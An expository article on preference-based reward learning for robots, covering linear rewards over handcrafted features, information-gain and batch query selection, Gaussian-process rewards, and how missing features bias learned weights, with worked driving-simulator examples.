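# Learning Reward Functions Directly from Trajectories Instead of Handcrafted Features

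## Rewards, trajectories, comparisons and the stated problem

Preference-based reward learning is a family of methods for learning what a person wants a robot or other agent to do. A program shows the person two examples of behaviour, and the person picks one. The program uses a series of these choices to fit a reward function, which gives higher scores to behaviour the person prefers. A planner can then search for the behaviour with the highest score. The same idea on a larger scale, usually with neural networks, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

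More obvious ways to teach a robot include demonstrating the task and scoring the robot's attempts. Stanford ILIAD's *Batch-Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, a blog post from Dorsa Sadigh's robotics laboratory, explains why neither works very well. Even an expert drone pilot will struggle to fly a set path as quickly as possible, and few people who watch a robot grasp an object could reliably rate the grasp on a scale of 0 to 10. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, add that people's preferences tend to differ from their own demonstrations, so someone who drives aggressively may well want a calmer car.

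Choosing between two options is easier, but each choice carries at most one bit of information, as Zhou and Biyik (2026) point out in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*. Asking one person thousands of questions is often impractical, so much of the research is about learning from fewer.

### A car with four features

This line of work starts with *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017), which took the idea of learning from comparisons from earlier work on label ranking and applied it to continuous motion. Its test case, which later researchers have repeatedly reused, was a simulated car. Two cars share a three-lane road. One follows a fixed path, and the person says how the other should drive.

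A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions over a fixed stretch of time, and a segment is a short piece of one. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of the simulator in which the state at each moment is eight numbers, four for each of two cars. The four numbers are the car's position across the road, its position along the road, its heading and its speed. A preference query is a question about which of two such trajectories, A or B, you would prefer the car to follow.

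A feature is a number computed from a trajectory. It is handcrafted if a designer fixed its formula before anyone answered a question. The table gives the formula for each of the car's four handcrafted features at a single time step, then the feature's total over ten steps for two invented trajectories, A and B. In A, the car holds its speed and passes close to the other car, which is in the next lane. In B, it slows to half speed and stays behind.

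| Feature | Value at one time step | Total for A | Total for B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | exp(−30d²), where d is the distance to the nearest lane centre | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Speed | −(v − 1)², where v is the car's speed | 0 | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| Heading | sin θ, where θ = 90° is straight ahead | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Distance to the other car | −exp(−(7Δx² + 3Δy²)), for gaps Δx across and Δy along the road | −6.2 | −1.2 | −5.0 |

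The last three formulas are from Katz and colleagues. The lane formula, shown here without its rescaling constant, is from *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) because the version Katz and colleagues print lacks the factor of −30 and would grow as the car strayed from its lane.

These formulas include small decisions made by the designer. Lane centres lie 0.17 apart, so a car straddling the line between two lanes is 0.085 from either centre and scores 0.80 on lane keeping, compared with 1 for a car in the middle of its lane. Some drivers would mind straddling much more than this difference suggests, but the designer has fixed the formula for all of them, and asking more questions about the weights can't change it.

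The four features together form a vector, φ. Bıyık and Sadigh, like Sadigh and colleagues before them, assume a linear reward:

R(A) = w · φ(A)

Here w is a vector with one weight per feature, and the dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. With φ fixed, learning what the person wants means learning the four weights. The car's features are sums over time steps, but features don't have to be. For a simulated machine that tosses a ball, Bıyık and Sadigh use the ball's maximum altitude, which depends on the trajectory as a whole.

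### What one answer reveals

Suppose the person prefers A. Under the linear reward this means w · φ(A) > w · φ(B). Moving everything to one side gives

w · (φ(A) − φ(B)) > 0

Bıyık and Sadigh write ψ for the difference φ(A) − φ(B). The answer depends on the two trajectories only through the sign of w · ψ. In the example, ψ = (0, 2.5, 0, −5.0). Both trajectories score the same on lane keeping and heading, so the answer gives no information about the weights of those features. The model also ignores anything φ leaves out. If two trajectories have identical features but one of them brakes in a way the person hates, ψ is zero and the model treats both answers as equally likely, whatever w is.

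People are not perfectly consistent, so the usual approach attaches a probability to each answer. The Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank sports teams from match results, sets the chance of preferring A at

P(A) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · ψ))

Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(R(A)) gives the second form, which again depends only on w · ψ. A cautious person might have w = (0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.7), with the largest weight on distance to the other car. Then w · ψ = 0.4 × 2.5 − 0.7 × 5.0 = −2.5, and P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(2.5)), or about 0.08. This person should choose the slower trajectory roughly 92 times in 100.

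If answers followed the sign rule exactly, doubling every weight would change nothing, which is why Bıyık and Sadigh restrict w to a length of at most 1. In the logistic formula, the length of w matters because a longer vector means more decisive answers, and the scale of the features matters too. Averaging the features over the ten steps instead of summing them would shrink w · ψ to −0.25 and raise P(A) to 0.44, which is close to indifference. Zhou and Biyik handle scale with a separate constant β, which multiplies the reward and represents how reliably the person picks the better option. They also replace w · φ with a neural network that scores each time step, and keep the rest of the formula.

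### Updating a belief and choosing the next question

A few answers are not enough to determine w, so these methods keep a belief, which is a probability distribution over the person's possible weight vectors. At the start, every vector of length at most 1 is equally likely. After each answer, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each candidate w by the probability of that answer given w, then rescales so that the total is 1.

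A simplified example has only two candidates: the cautious w above, and a hurried w′ = (0.5, 0.8, 0.3, 0.1) that puts most weight on speed. The probability of answering B is 0.92 under the cautious vector and 0.18 under the hurried one. If the two start out equally likely and the person answers B, the odds become roughly 84 to 16 in favour of the cautious vector. Real beliefs are continuous, and the updated distribution has no simple formula, so Bıyık and Sadigh work with 1,000 vectors sampled from it. To speed up the sampling, they also replace the logistic curve with a cruder one, min(1, exp(w · ψ)) for an answer of A, with the sign of w · ψ reversed for B. In the example this gives 82 to 18, close to the logistic result.

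Active learning means choosing the next question by how much the learner expects to learn from the answer. Sadigh and colleagues chose the pair of trajectories that would remove the most "volume" from the belief, where volume is roughly the total weight of the candidates that an answer counts against. Because either answer was possible, they judged each pair by the answer that would remove less. In their driving simulator, this method converged on the right reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions actively. They then ran a study with people.

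Volume removal can give its highest score to a comparison that teaches nothing. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the two expected amounts always add up to one, so the highest possible score is one half. Two identical trajectories reach that score because every candidate w gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024), the extended version of the 2018 paper, cites failure cases of volume removal and uses information gain instead. Information gain, also called mutual information, is the expected fall in uncertainty about the reward from one answer. It is high when the answer is hard to predict overall but each plausible w, taken alone, predicts it confidently. With the two candidates above, comparing A and B has an information gain of about 0.46 bits, while comparing two identical trajectories has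 none.

Finding a good question takes time because the program must search over starting positions and the controls for both trajectories, and must sample the belief again after each answer. For the car, this took Bıyık and Sadigh an average of 79 seconds per question. They reduced the average to about 5.5 seconds by choosing questions in batches of ten, before the person had answered any question in the batch. Several people can also answer a batch in parallel if their preferences are similar enough to pool. However, the later questions in a batch cannot benefit from the answers to the earlier ones, so the person may have to answer more questions. A careless choice would also fill the batch with near-copies of one good question.

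### The problem as Bıyık and Sadigh stated it

All of this takes φ as given. Bıyık and Sadigh close their discussion by noting that they used handcrafted feature transformations. They plan to learn those transformations along with the preferences, that is, "to learn the reward function directly from trajectories". For this they want new ways of choosing batches that need few answers from the person and little computing time per question.

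The stated problem has three requirements: learn the features as well as the weights, ask few questions, and produce the questions quickly. Each would be manageable alone, but they conflict because keeping φ fixed is what reduces both the number of questions and the time needed to produce them. Four weights can be learned from some tens of answers, and in the 2018 user study about 70 were enough for safe and sensible driving. The small network that Katz and colleagues later trained to supply one extra feature has 601 parameters by their description (four inputs, 100 hidden units, one output). That is a much larger space to be uncertain about, though it doesn't follow that the network needs 150 times as many answers, since many settings of a network behave alike. Zhou and Biyik observe that earlier work on information gain kept to small models, such as linear ones, because the method has to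 draw samples from the belief.

The blog post makes the linear assumption sound milder than this. A footnote calls it "pretty mild" because the features could be the embeddings of a neural network, the internal numbers a trained network computes from its input. This is a fair point about the formula, since φ can be arbitrarily complicated in w · φ. But someone still has to train that network on some data before the first question, and the post itself lists a framework that also learns the feature transformations as future work.

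Six years later, this was still future work. Biyik and colleagues end their 2024 version with nearly the same paragraph, noting that they handcrafted the features and plan to learn them along with the preferences, using few queries generated quickly in batches. They now cite Katz and colleagues as an example of how to do this, and they have dropped the phrase about learning directly from trajectories. They may have narrowed their aim, since Katz and colleagues keep the handcrafted features and add to them, or they may just have edited the text. The older set-up is also still in use. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses the same linear reward, answer model and kind of belief over w, and focuses on creating environments that make for better questions. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) allows features to be handcrafted, learned or extracted from a language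 model, but assumes that a candidate set is available.

Researchers have responded to the problem in four main ways. Some keep the handcrafted features and improve the questions they ask people. This keeps learning fast and requires few answers, but the designer must still choose φ. Katz and colleagues add a learned feature to the handcrafted ones to capture what the designer missed. A third group drops handcrafted features and trains a neural network to map raw states or images to reward. This approach, called end-to-end reward learning, is the closest to the problem as worded in 2018. A fourth group obtains a representation (the features a model has learned, on which a reward can be built) before asking about preferences. Either people teach the features one at a time, or researchers extract them from earlier tasks and pretrained models.

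These approaches differ on three points. The first is whether the program can estimate its uncertainty once the reward is no longer four weights. Without that estimate, it has no basis for choosing questions. The second is whether choosing questions in batches still helps when the features change during learning. The batch methods of 2018 treat two questions as similar when their ψ vectors are close, and ψ depends on φ. The third is whether the learned reward is the right one. A reward can accurately predict a person's choices on held-out comparisons and still produce bad behaviour when a planner optimises it. This is called reward misidentification, and a flexible model has more ways to fail like this than a weighted sum of four terms.

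## Keeping handcrafted features and choosing questions in batches

The main argument for keeping handcrafted features is that they require less computation. In *APReL*, which presents a software library that collects these methods, Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh say that researchers commonly assume a linear reward because it keeps the Bayesian calculations tractable. With four features, a thousand sampled weight vectors describe the belief over the weights fairly well. The program can also compute φ for every trajectory in advance, and then needs only four multiplications to find the reward of any trajectory under any candidate w.

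Fixed features also give the program more freedom in which trajectories it shows people. Biyik and colleagues point out that it can learn the true weights from comparisons between bad trajectories, provided the comparisons cover the feature space well. The cars on screen don't have to drive sensibly, because the same weights apply to good and bad driving.

The weights are also easy to interpret. In their 2018 user study, Bıyık and Sadigh could see from the weights that two of their ten participants had unusual views about collisions. One preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road. The second regarded some collisions as near misses and accepted them to keep up speed. The estimates for these two people were also less certain than those for the rest. Anyone checking a reward before using it in a real car would want to know all this, and it is easy to find with only four labelled weights.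 The drawback, as Katz and colleagues stress, is that a designer may leave out something the person cares about.

### Scoring a single question

Volume removal and information gain start from the same numbers. For a question about trajectories A and B, each sampled weight vector w gives a probability P(A | w) that the person will answer A. Write p̄ for the average of these probabilities over all the samples. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the 2018 version of volume removal scores the question as

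min(p̄, 1 − p̄)

On average, an answer of A removes 1 − p̄ of the belief and an answer of B removes p̄.

A question gets the top score whenever p̄ is one half. A useless comparison between two identical trajectories therefore scores as high as an excellent question on which half the candidates are almost certain of A and the other half almost certain of B. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) identified this flaw and gives the example of a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, at anything from 0 to 10 metres per second. The question that splits this range most evenly is whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1, and nobody can tell those apart.

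Information gain subtracts the part of the uncertainty that comes from the person:

h(p̄) − average of h(P(A | w))

Here h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty, in bits, about an answer with probability p. The first term measures the program's uncertainty about the answer, and the second measures the person's expected uncertainty, averaged over the candidates. When every candidate gives the answer a probability of 50%, both terms equal 1 and the gain is zero. When half the candidates give it a probability near 1 and the other half near 0, the first term is about 1, the second is close to 0, and the gain is almost a full bit. For the cautious and hurried drivers introduced earlier, the terms are 0.992 and 0.536, so the gain is 0.46 bits. Both terms use the same samples, so information gain takes about as long to compute as volume removal.

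*Asking Easy Questions* attributes the success of volume removal despite this flaw to the search for a question, which usually gets stuck at a local optimum that happens to be more useful than the global one. The cruder answer curve from 2018 may also have helped. When ψ is zero, min(1, exp(w · ψ)) gives both answers a likelihood of 1, so a program that scores questions with this curve would calculate that comparing identical trajectories removes nothing.

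Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules on four simulated tasks with 100 random rewards, and the robot learned faster with information gain on all four. They then recruited 15 people for driving and ball-tossing simulations and 12 for a real robot arm. Each person answered 30 questions per task, half from each rule, in random order. People found the information-gain questions easier on every task. They also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions in driving and tossing, the two tasks where the researchers asked about this. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) describes what looks like the same comparison on the same four tasks, so it shouldn't count as an independent replication.

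Information gain also provides a stopping rule. If each question places a burden on the person, such as the time it takes to answer, the program should stop once no question's expected gain outweighs its burden. To make that comparison, someone has to decide how many bits a minute of the person's time is worth.

The APReL library also includes a way to score questions by regret, which looks for pairs of weight vectors where acting on the wrong one would lose a lot of reward. According to Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, this needs fewer answers when the goal is to find the best trajectory rather than learn the whole reward function. That goal is reasonable for a robot that repeats one task, but a car that has to plan in traffic situations that the questions didn't cover needs the reward function itself.

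### Why nobody computes the best batch

A batch of ten questions needs a score of its own, because the value of one question depends on the others. Biyik and colleagues use the joint information gain, which is the expected fall in uncertainty about w from all ten answers together:

H(w) − E[H(w | I₁, …, I₁₀)]

H is the entropy of the belief, and I₁ to I₁₀ are the answers. If a question splits the belief in half and the person always answers correctly, asking it gives one bit of information. Asking it again adds nothing, but a different question that splits each half in two adds a second bit.

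Searching every possible batch for the one with the highest joint gain would take too long. The program starts with 500,000 candidate pairs of trajectories, generated by applying random controls, and keeps the 200 with the highest individual scores. There are about 2.25 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose a batch of 10 questions from these 200 pairs. A computer that scored a million batches per second would need about 700 years to try them all, and each score has to account for 1,024 possible combinations of answers.

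Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) state this objective differently, apparently by mistake. They write that they maximise the joint entropy of the answers conditional on w. In their model, the answers are independent once w is known, so this quantity is the sum of the entropies of the individual answers, and a batch of near-identical questions could maximise it. It is also the term that information gain subtracts. They presumably meant the joint entropy under the current belief about w, since their algorithms only make sense that way.

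### Five ways to fill a batch

The following methods all choose 10 questions from the same 200. After the person answers those 10, the program updates its belief, rescores all 500,000 pairs and chooses the next batch.

Greedy selection picks the ten questions with the highest individual scores. A small change to a trajectory barely changes the score, so many of the ten are likely to be nearly identical.

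Medoid selection groups the 200 ψ vectors into ten clusters by distance and takes one question from each, the medoid, which has the smallest average distance to the rest of its cluster. It doesn't use the cluster's average point because that point may not correspond to any pair of trajectories.

Boundary medoid selection adds a step before the clustering. It keeps only the ψ vectors on the convex hull, the surface of the smallest convex shape that contains all 200. Questions on the surface tend to be further apart, but finding the hull can be slow.

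Successive elimination finds the two closest ψ vectors, deletes the one with the lower score, and repeats this 190 times until ten questions remain.

The last method uses a determinantal point process, a probability distribution over subsets that gives diverse subsets a higher probability. Bıyık and Sadigh suggested the idea at the end of their 2018 paper. *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes* (2019) developed it with volume removal as the score, and the 2024 version uses information gain instead. The program first computes a similarity for every pair of questions:

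Sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖ψᵢ − ψⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

This equals 1 for two questions with the same ψ and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate that depends on σ. The program then multiplies each similarity by the two questions' scores. Leaving out an exponent that tunes how much the scores count, this gives a matrix with entries

Lᵢⱼ = qᵢ Sᵢⱼ qⱼ

where qᵢ is the score of question i. The probability of a batch is proportional to the determinant of the part of L that belongs to its questions. One way to picture this is to draw an arrow for each question, with its length set by the score and the angles between arrows set by the similarities. The determinant is the square of the volume that the arrows span. Long arrows in different directions span a large volume, and nearly parallel ones span almost none.

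Finding the batch with the largest determinant is also computationally hard, so the program builds the batch one question at a time. It starts with the highest-scoring question and keeps adding whichever question makes the determinant largest. Biyik and colleagues also devised a procedure with a better worst-case guarantee, but didn't use it in their experiments because it requires a lot of computation for large batches.

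### An example with three questions

Suppose there are three candidate questions and room for two. Their scores are 1, 1 and 0.8. Questions 1 and 2 are near-copies, with a similarity of 0.9. Question 3 has a similarity of 0.1 to question 1 and 0.2 to question 2. The matrix L is then:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.08 |
| Question 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.16 |
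| Question 3 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.64 |

For two questions, the determinant is the product of their diagonal entries minus the square of the entry they share:

- Questions 1 and 2: 1 × 1 − 0.9² = 0.19
- Questions 1 and 3: 1 × 0.64 − 0.08² ≈ 0.63
- Questions 2 and 3: 1 × 0.64 − 0.16² ≈ 0.61

Greedy selection would take questions 1 and 2, which have the highest scores. The determinant for questions 1 and 3 is more than three times as large as for questions 1 and 2, even though question 3 alone is less informative than question 2.

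Successive elimination gets much the same result here, deleting one of the two near-copies and keeping question 3. But if question 3's score were below about 0.44, the determinant would be largest for the two near-copies, while successive elimination would keep question 3 however low its score. Asking nearly the same question twice can be useful, since people make mistakes and a second answer can correct the first.

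### What the experiments found

Both papers measure learning by alignment, which is the cosine of the angle between the true weight vector and the average of the belief. It equals 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction.

The 2018 paper's clearest comparison comes from an artificial task in which the controls set the features directly. Bıyık and Sadigh ran it ten times with noisy simulated answers. Successive elimination did best of the batch methods, followed by boundary medoids, medoids and greedy selection, although some gaps were too small to be statistically clear. Choosing questions one at a time beat all four. They also tried five simulated tasks: the car, a lunar lander, a car climbing out of a valley, a swimming robot and the ball tosser. The batch methods were hard to tell apart on most of these, but successive elimination did better on the valley and tossing tasks.

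The 2024 experiments are larger and give a clearer ranking. Biyik and colleagues replaced the valley task with a robot arm reaching for an object, and simulated 100 different rewards on each task. Each simulated person answered six batches of ten questions, or nine batches for Lunar Lander. The researchers also tried simulated annealing, a general-purpose search method, directly on the joint information gain, and gave it as much time as the slowest of their own methods. From best to worst, the overall ranking was:

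1. the determinantal method
2. successive elimination
3. simulated annealing
4. boundary medoids
5. medoids
6. greedy selection

The determinantal method came first on every task except Lunar Lander, where successive elimination did. Lunar Lander has six features, while the other tasks have three or four. One task isn't enough to show whether the determinantal method generally loses its lead as features are added.

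The simulated people in the 2024 experiments always answered correctly. This probably makes methods that avoid near-duplicate questions look better than they are, because asking again has little value when the first answer is certain to be right.

The table shows the average number of seconds needed to produce one question.

| Task | One at a time, 2018 | In batches, 2018 | One at a time, 2024 | In batches, 2024 |
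|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 79 | 5.3–5.7 | 36 | about 3 |
| Lunar Lander | 177 | 4.1–4.2 | 69 | about 3 |
| Ball tossing | 149 | 3.8–4.3 | 46 | about 3 |
| Swimming | 189 | 3.8–4.1 | 146 | about 3 |
| Valley car | 96 | 3.8–4.0 | – | – |
| Robot arm | – | – | too slow to run | 3.3–3.7 |

Batching accounts for only part of these savings. As both papers acknowledge, the one-at-a-time method searched over continuous controls for each new question, while the batch methods chose from an existing pool of 500,000 pairs. As a rough estimate, at about 3 seconds per question, a batch of ten takes about 30 seconds to prepare, and most of that work would be needed even for one question. Choosing one question at a time from the pool should therefore take around 30 seconds per question. In the 2024 driving task, the pool would then save only about 6 of the original 36 seconds, and batching would account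 for the rest of the savings. In the swimming task, the pool alone would cut the time from 146 seconds to about 30.

The pool also affects how informative each question is. On Lunar Lander and ball tossing, the one-at-a-time method learned poorly in both papers because its continuous search often failed to find good questions, so the batch methods' lead on those tasks is weak evidence for batching. Continuous search worked well in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026), which used comparisons to tune the controller of a unicycle robot. Generating questions from the continuous range of controller settings gave the best result in every experiment, although choosing from a pool sometimes matched it.

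A comparison between batches and single questions from the same pool is missing. Biyik and colleagues expect to learn more per answer by choosing questions one at a time, but they considered this too slow to run. If the estimate of 30 seconds is right, some people might happily wait that long to answer fewer questions. Batches make more sense when several people are answering at once, or when someone wants to answer a set of questions in one sitting. The batch size can also change during training, and both papers suggest starting with small batches because the earliest answers provide the most information.

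The evidence from real people is more limited. Ten people with no experience of the simulators answered 150 questions for driving and 150 for ball tossing. The researchers judged that learning had roughly converged after about 70 answers for the car and about 100 for the tosser. The tossing weights fell into four groups, according to which basket people aimed for and how they felt about near misses. In one group the weights stayed uncertain because people weren't sure how to judge balls that landed between the baskets.

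The 2024 paper appears to report the same study again, and describes only its simulation results as new. The study chose every question by successive elimination with volume removal, so it shows that batches can work with real people, but not that they work better than random questions. It didn't test the determinantal method or information gain.

### What the 2018 theorem guarantees

Bıyık and Sadigh also prove a convergence theorem that compares greedy selection and successive elimination with the best adaptive strategy, which chooses each question based on all previous answers. With batches of size b, the two methods remove at least 1 − ε times as much volume as that strategy when they ask b ln(1/ε) times as many questions.

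The factor b greatly increases the number of questions needed for the guarantee. Suppose you want to be sure of removing 95% as much volume as the best strategy would with 20 questions. Since ln(1/0.05) is about 3, choosing one question at a time is guaranteed to do this within 60 questions. With batches of ten, the guarantee is 600 questions.

This is because the proof builds on an earlier result that asking the single best question in each round removes volume at the guaranteed rate. Greedy selection always includes that question, and successive elimination always keeps it, because that method deletes a question only when a better one is nearby. The proof then assumes that the other nine questions remove nothing, so the theorem applies equally to a carefully varied batch and to one with the best question and nine worthless ones. The theorem doesn't cover either medoid method, since the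 best question might not be the medoid of its cluster.

The theorem therefore shows only that batching can't do worse than asking one useful question per batch, so the case for diverse batches rests entirely on the experiments.

### Dropping linearity but keeping the inputs

A reward can use handcrafted features without being a weighted sum of them. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, write the reward as R(A) = f(φ(A)), where f can be any reasonably smooth function. Their belief about f is a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. The main assumption is that trajectories with similar features have similar rewards. Before any answers, the correlation between the rewards of two trajectories depends on

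exp(−θ‖φ(A) − φ(B)‖²)

where θ sets how quickly the similarity fades with distance. The full formula also fixes the reward of one reference trajectory at zero, because comparisons only reveal differences. When someone prefers A to B, the estimated reward rises around A and falls around B. The uncertainty shrinks in both places and stays large in parts of the feature space that no question has reached.

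This keeps the advantage of a belief that the program can use to choose questions. The information gain of a question has an approximate formula:

h(Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(2σ² + g))) − m

Here μ_A and μ_B are the expected rewards of the two trajectories, g is the variance of the difference between their rewards, σ describes how noisy the person's answers are, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, used in place of the logistic curve. The last term, m, is the uncertainty the person would have. For two identical trajectories, the expected rewards are equal and g is zero, so both terms equal 1 and the gain is zero, as it should be.

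In the user study, a robot arm played a version of mini-golf with eight targets. Each of ten people privately gave the targets scores from 2 to 9. The robot had no information about where the targets were and could vary only the speed and angle of its shot, which were also the two features used in the reward. A linear reward can't describe most preferences in this game. It can be higher for shots that are harder or further to the left, but its maximum is always at a corner of the range of speeds and angles, so it can't be highest for a target in the middle.

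After 15 questions with each method, the Gaussian process correctly predicted an average of 74% of each person's answers to new questions. A linear reward whose questions were also chosen by information gain predicted 62%, as did a Gaussian process with random questions. People also rated the final shots from 1 to 9, and the average scores were 6.9 for the Gaussian process, 5.1 for the Gaussian process with random questions and 3.4 for the linear reward. The ratings are probably the more persuasive result, because each person answered only five test questions.

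The game favoured the Gaussian process, as the researchers more or less acknowledge. A linear reward could work with features such as the distance to each target, but a designer would have to know where all the targets were. In simulations where the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, though the Gaussian process eventually caught up. The Gaussian process did better when the true reward was quadratic.

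For the car, a Gaussian process could take the plain distance from the lane centre as its input and learn from the person's answers how sharply the score should drop as that distance grows. The designer still has to choose distance, speed and the other inputs, and can't use many because each one adds computation. Bıyık and colleagues say using the whole trajectory as the input is often unrealistic, and they leave learning f and the features together to future work.

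### Better questions about given features

Researchers have recently gone back to linear rewards and looked for better questions. Tung, Hayes and Roncone's CRED method, for example, changes the environment, because a fixed one limits what a question can reveal. If every route to a customer crosses grass, comparing routes will not show how much a person minds gravel.

CRED has an inner search and an outer one. The inner search samples weight vectors from the program's belief, keeps a varied subset, and plans the best trajectory for each. The pair of trajectories with the highest information gain becomes the question. Each trajectory is what the robot would do if the corresponding weights were right, so the comparison tends to be between two sensible plans rather than two random ones. The outer search changes the environment, for example by turning grass into gravel on a map, to find the version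 that gives the best question. It uses a Gaussian process to predict the information gain of environments it hasn't tried.

Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, state that the robot knows the features. With ten simulated users on two navigation tasks, their method, CRED, converged within 15 rounds, while the next best method took about 25 and didn't always converge. The 2026 version adds a study with 25 people, who answered six questions per task with each method. Tung and colleagues told participants what to prefer, such as keeping a cup of coffee away from electronics, so that they could compare the learned rewards with a correct one. On the tabletop task, the median correlation between the learned and correct rewards was 0.97 for CRED and 0.75 for random trajectories in random environments, but the difference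 wasn't statistically significant. On the delivery task, the medians were 0.78 and 0.57, a significant difference.

These are good results for six answers, but CRED loses much of the speed that batches were meant to provide. It has to plan trajectories for every environment it considers, and in some tasks that means training a policy for each sampled weight vector. Both versions of the paper list computing time as a limitation.

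Another approach is to concentrate on features that earlier teaching covered badly. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may steer carefully around the laptop and forget about the person sitting beside it. The robot would then start its questions with a confident but wrong belief about how close it may go to people. Merker and colleagues first sort the features into well taught, underspecified and irrelevant. They use an existing method to look for statistical signs of neglect in the demonstrations, and a language model to judge which features don't matter for the task. They then edit the robot's belief so that it keeps what the demonstrations taught about the well-taught features, becomes flat for the underspecified ones, and stays close to zero for the irrelevant ones. Ordinary information gain then picks questions about the underspecified features, because those are the ones the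 robot is uncertain about.

In two simulated tasks with a robot arm, the edited belief recovered on average 13.0% more reward than the standard approach after five questions and 11.3% more after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one configuration. Merely suppressing the irrelevant features helped less, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from discarding misleading evidence.

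The robot can also tell people which feature it is unsure about. In a study with 12 people, the edited belief and the explanations each improved the learned reward, and the combination worked best. The study gave the robot the correct diagnosis, so it didn't test the effect of a wrong one. In simulation, mistaking a well-taught feature for an underspecified one made the robot start from a worse reward. When only one feature was underspecified, explanations helped at first but then made the reward worse, because someone who attends to a single feature gives no information about how to balance it against the others. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritize the named feature over the others.

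Each simulated scene had eight features, four of which were distractors such as the distance to a banana. A designer can include unnecessary features because the edited belief can push their weights towards zero, but questions about the weights can't add a feature the designer left out.

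## What fixed features leave out, and adding a learned one

Suppose two drivers have the same cautious weights for the car's four features, (0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.7), and differ only when another car is about to cross their path. The eager driver likes to pass ahead of it, and the patient driver likes to pass behind. The eager driver's true reward is half a point higher for passing ahead and half a point lower for passing behind, and the patient driver's is the reverse. None of the four features depends on which car is in front, so no choice of weights can describe this difference.

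### A question with nothing to teach

Suppose our car is in the middle lane, level with a car in the right-hand lane, and the two are about to swap lanes. The other car holds a speed of 0.8. In trajectory A, our car drives at 0.9 for five steps, crosses in front of the other car, and then drives at 0.7 for five steps. In trajectory B it drives at 0.7 first, crosses behind, and then drives at 0.9.

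Both trajectories total −0.5 on speed. The car moves across the road in the same way in both, so lane keeping and heading also match, as long as the sideways movement is symmetrical about the crossing. When the cars cross, the gap along the road is 0.5 in A and −0.5 in B, but the distance formula squares the gap, so both get −exp(−3 × 0.5²) = −0.47. Since all four features are equal, ψ is zero, and the answer model that Biyik and colleagues use predicts 50% whatever w is.

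The eager driver would actually choose A about 73 times in 100, and the patient driver about 27 times. Neither answer changes the belief, because Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of every candidate w by the same 0.5. The question's information gain is therefore zero, and a program that ranks questions by information gain puts it last, even though it separates the two drivers better than most questions do.

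### When speed gets the credit

A missing feature does more harm when it is correlated with a feature the model has. For example, passing ahead often means driving faster. Suppose the trajectory that passes ahead keeps full speed, the one that passes behind drops to half speed, and they match on everything else. Then ψ = (0, 2.5, 0, 0).

Both drivers value the extra speed at 0.4 × 2.5 = 1 point. Passing ahead adds another point for the eager driver and takes one away for the patient driver, so the true differences in reward are 2 and 0. In the model, only speed can account for these differences. After many such answers, the estimated speed weight approaches 2 / 2.5 = 0.8 for the eager driver and 0 for the patient driver, ignoring the limit on the length of w, although the true weight is 0.4 for both. More questions of this kind reduce the uncertainty in these estimates without correcting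 them.

The errors carry over to other situations. On an empty road, both drivers would choose full speed over half speed 73% of the time, but the learned rewards predict 88% for the eager driver and 50% for the patient one. In traffic, the eager driver's car would accept twice as much closeness to other cars as the driver would for the same gain in speed.

More varied questions reduce this bias. Half of them could compare a faster car that passes behind with a slower one that crosses ahead early and then drives slowly. The table gives the true chance that each driver picks the faster trajectory.

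| The faster car passes | Eager driver | Patient driver |
|---|---|---|
| ahead | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| behind | 0.50 | 0.88 |

Both rows have the same ψ, so the model has to predict the same probability for both. The best-fitting probability is about 0.69, which corresponds to a speed weight of 0.32 for either driver. This weight is much closer to 0.4, but the model now treats the two drivers as identical and underestimates how consistent each one is.

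### Detecting that no available reward fits

Apparent inconsistency can be a useful warning. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, use it to estimate whether any reward a robot can represent explains what a person is doing. Their robot learns from demonstrations and physical pushes instead of comparisons, but the answer model is closely related. The probability of demonstrating trajectory A is

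P(A | w, β) = exp(β w · φ(A)) / Σ exp(β w · φ(A′))

where the sum runs over 1,500 sampled trajectories. Most methods fix β, the constant for how reliably the person acts on their preferences. Bobu and colleagues estimate it together with w, and fix the length of w so that the two can't trade off. If some w explains the person well, β comes out high for that w. If β is low for every w, the robot probably lacks a feature.

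In one experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee. The robot had features for efficiency, distance to the table and distance to a laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, the robot became highly confident in the right weights from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. It had no feature for distance to the person, so when people tried to keep the cup away from their bodies, its belief spread over all the weights at the lowest values of β, as it should.

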